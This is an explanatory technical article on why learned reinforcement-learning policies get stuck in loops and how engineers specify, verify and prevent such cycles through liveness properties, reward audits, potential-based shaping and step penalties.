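# Ruling out undesired cycles in learned reinforcement learning policies

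## How a learned policy comes to repeat itself

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot controller or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A policy can reach its goal in nearly every test and still repeat the same few actions forever from some states. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) found policies that make a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot, alternate left and right turns endlessly, although every policy they examined had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

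Recent agents still get stuck in loops. *PokeRL* (2026) adds penalties to stop an agent that plays the video game Pokémon Red from looping, and *DeLoop* (2026) deals with language-model agents that reissue an action they have already run.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines a state as a snapshot of all the information the agent needs in order to decide, such as its position and the obstacles nearby. An action is one of the choices available in that state, and a reward is the number the agent receives afterwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise its return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to a given policy. In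 many learning methods, the agent first estimates these values and then acts greedily, taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state.

### The closed-loop system as a graph

Cycles occur in the closed-loop system formed by a policy and its environment, where each state and action lead to the next state. The policy alone has no cycles because it only maps observations to actions. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) points out that fixing the policy leaves no choice of action open and turns the system into a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The chain can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each state and an arrow to every state that can follow it, so questions about the system's behaviour become questions about the graph. A cycle is a sequence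 of steps that returns the system to a state it has already been in. It is undesired if it can repeat without end while the task makes no progress.

Suppose that the policy always picks the same action in the same state and that the environment always responds to that action in the same way. Each state then has exactly one successor, so a run that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. For example, if a run is in the same state at steps 3 and 7, step 8 must copy step 4, step 9 must copy step 5, and so on. If there are N states other than the goal, a run that has taken N steps without reaching the goal must have repeated a state, so it will never reach the goal. This test is practical for a small grid, but not for a robot with a camera, because N is astronomically large.

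"State" here must cover everything that affects what happens next, including any memory or clock inside the policy. A robot that returns to the same spot with different memory contents is in a different state.

### A corridor with one wrong arrow

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the goal at cell 4. The environment and the policy are both deterministic. The policy moves right in every cell except cell 2, where it moves left.

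| Starting cell | Cells visited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, … | never arrives |
| 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, … | never arrives |
| 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1, … | never arrives |
| 3 | 3, 4 | reaches the goal |

The policy succeeds every time it starts in cell 3 but fails from the other three starting cells. If nine in ten test runs start in cell 3, the measured success rate will be 90%. More runs with the same mix of starting cells won't correct this, because the rate depends on where the runs start.

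When transitions are random, a repeated state no longer proves an endless cycle. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a "slippery corridor" of three cells in which a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always moves right will often be in the same cell twice in a row, but it needs 1.25 attempts per cell on average and eventually arrives with probability 1.

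Randomness breaks a cycle only if it adds an arrow that leads out of it. With the same slips in the five-cell corridor, the agent that turns back in cell 2 still never reaches cell 3. It moves between cells 1 and 2 at irregular intervals instead of regular ones. If the policy itself is random and moves right from cell 2 one time in ten, the agent escapes with probability 1, but from cell 2 it needs 20 steps on average when 2 would be enough. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the task.

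### Four ways to learn the wrong arrow

Sometimes a policy repeats itself because the cycle earns the most reward, not because learning went wrong. Santana describes a world of two states, A and B, in which the agent earns 1 per step for staying in B and nothing otherwise, so the best policy is to go to B and stay there. The designer wanted that repetition. Now suppose that the designer of the corridor offers 5 for reaching the goal and, to encourage progress, adds a bonus of 1 for every step from cell 1 to cell 2. With γ = 0.9, moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while repeatedly going back to collect the bonus is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74. Moving right remains the best choice in every other cell. The policy with the wrong arrow in cell 2 is therefore optimal, and better training would only find it more reliably.

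Even when the reward is correct, small errors in the learned values can reverse the same arrow. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The true value of cell 3 is then 1 and that of cell 1 is 0.9801. If a network underestimates cell 3 by 0.01 and overestimates cell 1 by 0.01, its estimates are 0.99 and 0.9901, so a greedy agent in cell 2 turns left. It loses the entire reward because of errors of about one per cent. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), the online reissue of a conference paper from 2000, explains that even accurate value estimates can produce bad greedy policies when the discount factor is close to 1, because the policy depends only on how the estimates rank the possible next states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves an upper bound on the loss,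 which is 1.98 for these numbers and so exceeds the most the agent could lose.

*Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) comes close to measuring how often learned policies repeat themselves outside toy corridors. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate values on small planning problems (stacking blocks, running a lift, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane), then tested a deterministic greedy policy on 269 larger ones. It solved 209. When it also kept a record of visited states and moved to the best successor it had not yet visited, it solved 243. On the package problems, the count rose from 0 to 17 out of 28, although the routes were nearly ten times as long as the shortest ones where the two could be compared.

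Part of the problem there was that the network could not express facts such as which city a package is in while it is inside a vehicle, so Ståhlberg and colleagues supplied these facts as extra inputs. The agent then solved all 28 package problems when it kept a record of visited states, but only 4 without the record. The extra inputs had improved the values considerably but left most of the cycles in place. The researchers also note that some noise in the choice of action helps to avoid cycles, but they left it out because it blurs the results. A published success rate for a policy that acts with noise may therefore not indicate how well the same policy performs without it.

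*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) shows how an agent can get stuck moving back and forth between two cells. The agent is a grid planner with learned costs rather than a neural policy, and it always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear". Cell A has a value of 0.1, and its lowest neighbour is B, at 0.3. B's other neighbours are at 0.4, so the agent steps back to A and repeats the two moves indefinitely. Howard notes that a small penalty for undoing the last move breaks this cycle. The penalty would not break a cycle around a block of four cells, because no move there undoes the one before it.

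So far the agent has always known which cell it was in. Often an agent doesn't, and two states that need different actions may give the same observation. This is called partial observability, and a policy is memoryless if its action depends only on the current observation. Suppose the corridor's goal is moved to cell 2 and cells 1 and 3 look alike. The agent should go right from 1 and left from 3, but a deterministic memoryless policy must do the same in both. If it goes right, an agent that starts in cell 3 walks to the end of the corridor, turns round, comes back to 3, and walks to the end again. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, describes a similar case in an office building, where an agent on its way to a printer may land in either of two places that both look like "hall". There, any deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average.

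The agent can escape the cycle by choosing at random or by using memory. In the altered corridor, an agent that flips a fair coin in the two ambiguous cells reaches the goal in 3 steps on average from either cell. An agent that starts by going right, and remembers when it has just come back from the end wall, needs 1 step from cell 1 and 3 steps from cell 3. A clock can also serve as memory. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the agent learns at the start which of two goals is correct, then must pass through a long stretch of cells that all look the same. A deterministic policy that rotates through three rules, one per time step, reaches the correct goal in both cases.

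Researchers disagree about how much a policy gains from choosing actions at random. When the agent observes the full state and the number of states is finite, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal. Under partial observation, the best memoryless policy is generally random, as Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015) note in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) calls random strategies much more powerful in practice, since randomness can simulate memory to a certain extent. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) doubt that the advantage is general. They cite experiments that suggest otherwise and a proof that deterministic policies with a long enough finite history come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy, and they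 prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety are essential. Deterministic policies are easier to predict and check, but they are also the kind that can get stuck in a cycle permanently after a single repeated state.

A policy may also repeat itself in states the agent rarely or never met in training. If every training run starts in cell 3 and the agent soon learns to move right, it has hardly any experience of cell 2, and the network's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. Tests will probably start in cell 3 too, so they may miss a cycle that involves cell 2.

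Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, demonstrate this failure with an agent that must name the piece of clothing in a picture. A right answer ends the episode. After a wrong one, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture. They trained it with DQN, a standard method that learns values with a neural network. On new pictures, the policy either named the garment at once or gave the same wrong answer at every step. The reward penalized this repetition, but the agent had learned the right label for every training picture, so it no longer learned what to do after repeated mistakes. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that ruled out labels already tried, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

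Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training creates a kind of partial observability. The picture determines the label, but the agent cannot tell which of several rules for reading pictures is true, so the label is effectively hidden from it. Memory and randomness again offer ways out. Suppose the agent gives one label a probability of 80% and another 20%. If it always guesses the likelier label, the expected number of guesses is infinite, because it never succeeds when that label is wrong. If it remembers and rules out wrong guesses, it needs 1.2 guesses on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose labels at random in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, here two to one, which takes 1.8 guesses on average. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) gives a starker example, a branching tree in which either of two end points may be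 the rewarded one. A deterministic memoryless policy follows the same path every time and earns about half of what a policy that tries both can earn.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods that simply encourage random actions can still do arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be. For example, an agent should act decisively in a maze like those it trained on but explore in an unfamiliar one.

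Engineers have two main remedies. They can change the rewards and penalties so that training favours policies that make progress, or they can use a verification program that covers every permitted input to search the finished policy for states from which it cycles. Changing the rewards makes cycles rarer but, as Amir and colleagues observe, typically carries no formal guarantee. Verification leaves the policy unchanged and can prove that a given cycle is absent, to the extent that its model of the environment is accurate.

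## Stating which cycles are forbidden

"The agent must not loop" is too vague for either remedy. A penalty needs a rule for when it applies. A verifier, which is a program that searches for a proof that a requirement holds or a case that breaks it, needs a requirement that every run either meets or breaks. To make the requirement precise, the engineer first decides what counts as a state, then which cycles are harmful, and then how soon and with what certainty the agent must make progress.

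### Choosing the state

A repeated state proves an endless cycle only if the state holds everything that affects what happens next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the Markov property, meaning that the future depends only on the present state and action. The state used for checking must therefore include what the agent cannot observe, such as the unseen part of a room, and anything the policy remembers.

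Suppose a policy for the five-cell corridor has one bit of memory. It always moves right, except on its first visit to cell 2, when it sets the bit and moves left. Starting from cell 0, the agent visits cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4. A check that records only the cell reports a cycle when the agent returns to cell 1. But the bit has changed by then, so the agent is in a new state, and it reaches cell 4 in six steps in total.

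The state can also include too much information. If the engineer adds a step counter that neither the policy nor the environment uses, an agent that bounces between cells 1 and 2 forever is in a new state at every step, so a search for repeated states won't find the cycle.

A timer belongs in the state when it affects the run. For tasks that end after T steps, *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends showing the agent the remaining time, T − t. Otherwise, states that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, and the ending seems random. The model used for the check should include a time limit only if that limit will still exist after deployment. Training programs often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps. If the engineer copies that limit into the model, every cycle in the model ends when the time runs out, while the real robot would continue.

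Sometimes the state can't include everything that affects what happens next. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) has this problem with Aurora, a neural controller that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. The state holds Aurora's last ten sets of measurements and its current output, but not the other traffic that influenced those measurements. The paper therefore allows each state several successors, which share the nine most recent sets and differ in the new one. A proof covers every successor the model allows, but a violation may depend on one that never occurs in practice. For language-model agents, *DeLoop* uses a rougher substitute for the full state and counts a loop whenever the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

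### Wanted and undesired cycles

A walking robot's joints pass through the same angles at every stride. Walking is not a cycle if the state includes the robot's position, because the position changes with each stride. Without position, walking looks the same as marching on the spot. A security robot on patrol returns to the same state even when position is included, and this cycle is desired.

The engineer can separate these cases by naming the good states, in which the task has just made progress. A cycle is undesired if it contains no good state. In the corridor, the only good state is cell 4. A patrol needs a separate requirement for each checkpoint, because otherwise a robot that circled the first one forever would pass. For a gait, a good state might be one in which the body has moved forward since the last stride, in which case the state must also include the earlier position. Similarly,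 Aurora's state includes its output because a good state is one in which the controller raises its sending rate.

Repetition may also be harmless only while there is nothing to do. In *Session 9 Liveness*, a lesson on checking algorithms, Lamport discusses programs that share a resource. A program may stay idle indefinitely, but once it requests the resource, it must eventually get it. He calls this requirement "P leads to Q", meaning that whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. For a delivery robot, P could be "an order is waiting" and Q "the order has arrived", so the robot may sit at its dock all night if no orders come in.

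### Four properties on the corridor

With the state and the good states settled, the engineer can choose among four properties.

1. No state repeats before the agent reaches the goal.
2. No listed pattern of k actions repeats in place. That is, there is no state from which the policy takes the k actions and ends up in the state where it began. Amir and colleagues used this form for the Turtlebot, with patterns made up of left and right turns.
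3. A good state recurs forever.
4. The agent makes progress within N steps, so any N + 1 consecutive states include at least one good state.

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about whole runs, the third property is □◇G, where G means "the state is good", ◇ means "eventually" and □ means "always". It holds if, at every point in the run, a good state is present or still to come. It fails if no good state occurs from some point on, so its negation is ◇□B, "eventually always bad", where B means "not good". When a task ends, Lamport treats the run as if it repeated its last state forever, so an agent that reaches the corridor's goal and stops there satisfies □◇G.

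The table shows the results of checking four policies against the four properties from every starting cell. The listed pattern is left–right (in either order), N is 4, and an agent that moves left in cell 0 hits the wall and stays in that cell.

| Policy | No state repeats | No left–right in place | Goal recurs forever | Goal within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | holds | holds | holds | holds |
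| Left in cell 2, otherwise right | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Left in cell 0, otherwise right | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Turns back once in cell 2, using memory | holds | holds | holds | fails |

The pattern check misses the agent that pushes against the wall, because "left" on its own isn't one of the listed patterns. The four-step deadline rejects the policy that turns back once, although that policy always arrives and would pass with N = 6.

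All four properties concern several decisions together. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) distinguish step-wise checks, which examine one decision at a time, from multi-step checks, which follow the policy and environment over time. They consider step-wise tools more mature, but ruling out cycles generally requires multi-step checks. A single move left in cell 2 does no lasting harm, and the agent is trapped only if it moves left every time it returns there. An engineer could forbid every move left, but that would also reject the policy that turns back once and then reaches its destination.

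The first and third columns of the table agree, as they must for any deterministic system with finitely many states and a single goal to reach. With infinitely many states, they can differ. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues point out in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* that a run can then fail to make progress without ever repeating a state. For example, a robot that must reach a charger might, at each step, cover half the remaining distance to a point one metre short of it. The robot would never return to an earlier position and never reach the charger.

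### Safety, liveness and the bound N

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the difference exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is a point in the run after which no continuation could satisfy the property, so a finite run is enough to show the violation. Every finite run has some continuation that satisfies a given liveness property, so only an infinite run can violate it.

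□◇G is a liveness property. After a thousand steps between cells 1 and 2, the sequence could still continue with 3, 4, so the thousand steps alone don't violate it. Lamport adds that someone who knows the algorithm may be able to infer that the good state will never come. In the corridor, the engineer knows that the policy and the environment are deterministic, so a single repeated state proves that the agent will move between cells 1 and 2 forever.

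Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, turn this inference into a general method for finite models. If any run never reaches the goal, then one such run is a lasso, a path that leads into a loop. They add to the model a recorder that can save one state during the run and a flag that switches on when the agent reaches the goal. A violation occurs when the agent returns to the saved state with the flag still off, so a program that can only check safety properties will find it. These additions enlarge the model, and the corridor's 5 states become as many as 60.

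The bound N is a simpler way to turn liveness into safety. Once a run has passed through N + 1 bad states in a row, no later state can undo the violation, so "progress within N steps" is a safety property. It is also stronger than □◇G, because an agent that always makes progress within N steps makes progress forever. Biere and colleagues note that the two become equivalent when N is as large as the number of states, but they call counting up to that number extremely inefficient, because the search must always run to the worst case.

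Amir, Schapira and Katz prove liveness for Aurora in a related way. They search for k consecutive bad states, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, the good state must recur forever, and Aurora always reaches it within k − 1 steps.

Critics of liveness properties object that "eventually" could mean a billion years. Lamport replies that an algorithm that never finishes won't finish in a billion years either, so a failed check is still informative. He regards liveness as a useful compromise between checking only safety and working out exact running times. But if a robot's battery lasts 500 steps, the engineer should base N on the battery, since a proof that the robot arrives after 10,000 steps would be useless. Other tasks may have no single N. A robot that moves one metre per step towards a charger always arrives, but if it can start at any distance, no fixed number of steps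 is enough for every starting point. In a warehouse, the walls limit the distance and therefore the number of steps.

### When transitions are random

In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, a policy violates a temporal-logic formula if any possible run from a permitted start fails it. This definition is too strict for the slippery corridor. The policy that always moves right violates □◇G because the agent could slip at every step, even though such a run has probability zero. Setting a deadline N doesn't help, because the agent can slip for more than N steps in a row, however large N is.

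One solution is to assume fairness, which rules out such runs without using probabilities. Lamport describes two versions. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible must eventually happen. This is enough for the agent that always moves right, because a successful move remains possible while it is stuck in a cell. It isn't enough for the policy that turns back in cell 2 nine times in ten, because that agent keeps returning to cell 1, where the move to cell 3 is not possible. That policy needs strong fairness, under which a step that becomes possible infinitely often must eventually happen. Neither assumption indicates how long the agent will take.

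Otherwise the engineer can require the agent to reach the goal with probability one, with probability at least p, or within an expected number of steps. The policy that turns back nine times in ten meets the first requirement. It takes 20 steps on average from cell 2, but the number varies widely. The agent has only a 65% chance of arriving within 20 steps, and it needs 58 steps for a 95% chance. Requiring the agent to arrive by a deadline with a given probability is therefore often closer to what a robot's user needs than requiring an average.

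Now suppose there are no slips but each move has a 1% chance of permanently jamming the wheels. An agent that always moves right from cell 0 arrives with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. This meets a requirement of 95% but not a requirement of probability one. The agent's expected time is infinite because some runs never end, although the average over successful runs is finite.

The engineer should also apply p to each starting state separately. Otherwise the deterministic policy with the wrong arrow in cell 2 could pass a 90% requirement because most runs start in cell 3.

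### Requirements that are too strict or too narrow

A requirement may forbid the only behaviour available. If someone locks a door between cells 3 and 4, every policy violates □◇G, and the engineer learns nothing about the policy from the failed check. Likewise, a robot with obstacles on all sides can only turn on the spot, so it violates a ban on cycling in place whatever it does. Amir and colleagues exclude this situation from their Turtlebot checks.

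Exclusions also need care, because they can rule out every state. Suppose the engineer considers only states in which the sensors report two metres of free space, but the sensors have a range of one metre. No state qualifies, so nothing can violate the requirement and the verifier reports success. Before relying on a proof, the engineer can use the verifier to find one state that meets the conditions.

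A requirement may also cover only the cycles someone thought of, like the left–right check that missed the agent at the wall. For the Turtlebot, the natural requirement is that it eventually makes progress towards its target, but Amir and colleagues had no map with which to formulate this, so they checked for cycles in place instead. Their list contains alternating left and right turns and twelve 30° turns in the same direction. It covers every cycle in place if the policy is deterministic and has no memory, and the obstacles don't move. The robot has twelve headings and each turn takes it to a neighbouring one, so it can repeat itself only by going back and forth between two neighbours or all the way round. A policy with memory could also repeatedly turn left twice and then right twice. A robot that keeps driving round a pillar would pass all these checks, because it doesn't stay in place.

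## Removing rewards that pay for cycling

Before training starts, the engineer can check whether the reward function rewards any of the forbidden cycles, as the corridor's bonus for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 did. Faulty reward functions are common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws.

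### Adding up the reward around a closed path

To check a reward function, the engineer picks a state, follows a path that returns to it, and adds up the rewards along the way. If the sum is positive, the agent can collect it each time it repeats the path.

Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor gives a reward of 1 for each step right, nothing for a step left, and another 10 for reaching cell 4. A step right followed by a step left returns the agent to the same cell with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts in cell 1 and alternates forever earns 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50.3. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × 11, or about 12.8. The best policy under this reward goes right to cell 3, one step from the goal, and then turns back.

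Lowering the discount factor or raising the goal reward can make the direct route worth more than the cycle, but the rewards around the cycle still sum to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating from cell 1 is worth only 5.3 and the direct route 10.8. Alternating becomes worth more once the discount factor rises above about 0.955, which can easily happen if someone reuses the reward for a longer corridor. The goal reward needed to prevent cycling also grows with the discount factor. It has to exceed about 49 when the discount factor is 0.99 and about 499 when it is 0.999.

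In a finite graph, the engineer doesn't need to list every closed path, because each one breaks up into simple cycles that visit no state twice. Standard shortest-path algorithms can detect a simple cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero. For a robot that moves through continuous space, the engineer can in practice check each kind of cycle it could perform, such as a step forward and back, a turn left and right, or a lap of the room.

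In a well-known early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). In their first experiments, as quoted in Klassen's course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earned the reward for 40 metres of progress, and 25 laps would have earned as much as riding the whole kilometre.

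### Paying for differences in potential

The natural repair is to charge the agent for riding away exactly what it earns for riding back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, turned this idea into a general rule called potential-based shaping. The engineer attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, usually a higher number for states that seem closer to the goal. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the original reward plus

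F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later potential term except the last. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the run continues, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts.

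Shaping therefore can't change which policy is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best. Klassen derives this from the Bellman equation, which sets the optimal value of an action equal to its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. He adds that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, because the shift by −Φ(s) applies to every policy.

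In the corridor, the designer can drop the bonus for steps right and use the cell number as the potential, with 0 at the goal. A step from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, and the step back earns 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01. Starting from cell 1, alternating forever has a return of −1 and the direct route has a return of 8.8. Without shaping, the returns would be 0 and 9.8, so shaping leaves the gap at 9.8.

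The goal needs a potential of 0 because the run ends there, so no later step can cancel the shaping reward. Leaving it at 4 would do no harm in the corridor, where it would only raise the reward for arriving. But a robot's run can also end in a crash. If the potential is high near the target and the designer doesn't set it to 0 after a crash, a robot that crashes beside the target keeps most of its shaping reward.

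Klassen notes that the optimal value of each state would make an ideal potential. In the corridor, every step right would then earn 0 and a step left from cell 2 would immediately lose about 0.2, so the agent could learn from single steps without waiting to reach the goal. In practice, the designer has to guess these values. For a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the slides use −d/0.8 as a rough estimate, where d is the number of cells to the goal. A poor guess may slow learning, but it doesn't change the optimal policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, and that a simple shift of the potential can increase it.

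Shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is bad. If the original reward gives 1 for each step right and 0 for each step left, cycling earns as much reward after adding a potential as it did before. Shaping also doesn't widen the gap in value between the correct action and the wrong one, which determines how accurate the learned values must be.

### When a run is cut short

The potentials cancel only if the run continues indefinitely or ends in a state with potential 0. If training cuts the run off at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains.

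Suppose the corridor's goal gives a reward of only 2, the potential is still the cell number, and each run stops after 10 steps. From cell 1, the direct route earns 0.99² × 2 − 1, or about 0.96. An agent that goes to cell 3 and then alternates between cells 3 and 2 ends the run in cell 3, so it earns 0.99¹⁰ × 3 − 1, or about 1.71. This cycling is now the best policy, even though the shaping is potential-based at every step.

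The correction depends on why the run stops. If the task has a real deadline, the designer should set the potential to 0 at the final step, whatever state the agent is in. If the limit exists only in training, the learning method should add the estimated value of the last state, as if the run had continued. That estimate already includes −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the leftover doesn't fade even in an endless run. If an agent alternates between cells 1 and 2, the running total of the shaping reward goes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and never settles. Klassen therefore assumes in this case that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1 and that the potential there is 0. The first assumption excludes policies that cycle forever, which are the ones an engineer is worried about.

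### Why only differences are neutral

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, determine whether any other progress reward could also be safe around cycles. They study agents that work through long visual tasks, such as finding which of several images contains a given word. They measure progress as a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of subgoals that a checking program has confirmed. A progress reward F(φ, ψ) is the amount the agent receives when its progress changes from φ to ψ. They call F loop-neutral if it adds up to zero over every sequence of progress levels that ends where it began.

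Their theorem is that F is loop-neutral exactly when F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h. If F has this form, the terms cancel around any loop as they did above. For the other direction, let F be loop-neutral and define h(x) as F(0, x). F must sum to zero around the loop 0 → x → 0, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). It must also sum to zero around the loop 0 → φ → ψ → 0, so h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, which rearranges to F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

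The proof relies on jumps between any two progress levels, which a corridor doesn't allow, but a similar argument works wherever every state can reach every other. Let h(s) be the sum of rewards along any path from a fixed starting state to s. All paths to s have the same sum, because adding the same return path to any of them makes a loop whose rewards sum to zero.

Chen and colleagues contrast their reward with a cumulative one, which rewards the current level of progress at every step, even when the agent stands still. Take a task with ten equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and a limit of 20 steps. An agent that completes nine subgoals on the first step and then waits collects 20 × 0.9 = 18. One that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step collects 10.5. In their experiment, a small model rewarded for changes in progress fully completed 25.8% of 500 test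 tasks. The same model completed 22.6% with the cumulative reward and 23.8% with no progress reward, so the cumulative reward may have been worse than none. They didn't measure how often the agents repeated themselves.

The theorem leaves out discounting. If a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a discount factor γ below 1, this equals potential-based shaping plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. The agent then gains reward by staying in high-potential states and loses reward by staying in states with negative potential. The extra term is small per step but can add up, as it does in the Turtlebot example below.

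Loop-neutrality is also stricter than necessary to prevent cycles, since a reward with a slightly negative total around every cycle would prevent them too. Its advantage is that adding a loop-neutral reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* includes a related result, that any other added reward may make a suboptimal policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this work and characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies.

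### Charging for every step

The simplest way to make the total reward around a cycle negative is to subtract a small fixed amount, called a step penalty, from the reward at every step. In the corridor with the faulty bonus, a step penalty of c changes the total around the two-step cycle from 1 to 1 − 2c, which is negative for any c above 0.5. By design, the penalty changes which policies are optimal, since it also favours shorter routes.

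The theory behind this treats the task as a shortest-path problem in which the moves may be random. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, consider an agent that minimises its expected total cost, without discounting, on the way to a destination where no further costs arise. They call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. Their main result needs two conditions:

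- at least one proper policy exists;
- every improper policy has an infinite cost from at least one state.

If there are finitely many states and actions, these conditions guarantee that some optimal policy is proper. An improper policy can't be optimal, because its cost is infinite from at least one state. The Bellman equation also has exactly one solution, and repeatedly updating the values of all states converges to it from any starting estimate.

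When nothing is random, a policy that cycles has an infinite cost if and only if the costs around its cycle total more than zero. This is the same check as the audit, with costs in place of rewards. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2009), a set of lecture notes, points out that the second condition holds if every state other than the destination has a positive cost.

The notes also give an example in which a cycle with zero cost can trap the agent. From state 1, the agent can finish at a cost of −1 (a reward of 1) or move to state 2 for free. From state 2 it can only return to state 1, also for free. The Bellman equation becomes J(1) = min{−1, J(2)} and J(2) = J(1), where J is the cost still to come. The right answer is −1 for both states, but −5 for both also solves the equation. An agent that starts with the estimate −5 never corrects it and moves back and forth forever, expecting a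 reward that doesn't exist. With a cost of 0.1 per move, the only solution is J(1) = −0.9 and J(2) = −0.8, and the agent finishes. So it is risky to reward only reaching the goal when there is no discounting.

A step cost can't help if no proper policy exists. In the corridor where each move has a 1% chance of permanently jamming the wheels, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so the designer can't use expected cost to tell good policies from bad ones. The designer can fix this by making a jam end the run with a fixed penalty.

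In an infinite state space, a run can end with probability 1 and still take infinitely many steps on average. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) therefore requires a proper policy to finish within a finite expected number of steps. A fixed step cost also penalises endless runs that never repeat a state. The robot that keeps halving its distance to a point one metre short of its charger takes infinitely many steps, so its total cost is infinite. If the designer based the cost on distance travelled instead, the total would be finite, because the moves keep shrinking.

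### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, a penalty of c at every step adds up to only c/(1 − γ), even if the agent never reaches the goal. The agent will choose never to reach it if every route there has a larger total discounted penalty.

Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and going through the only door to the goal adds a penalty of 120. Cycling forever has a total discounted penalty of 100, so the optimal policy never goes through the door. Without discounting, the total penalty for cycling would be infinite, and the agent would go through the door. Distance alone can't cause this problem, because a route of n steps without the door penalty has a total discounted penalty of 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is always less than 100.

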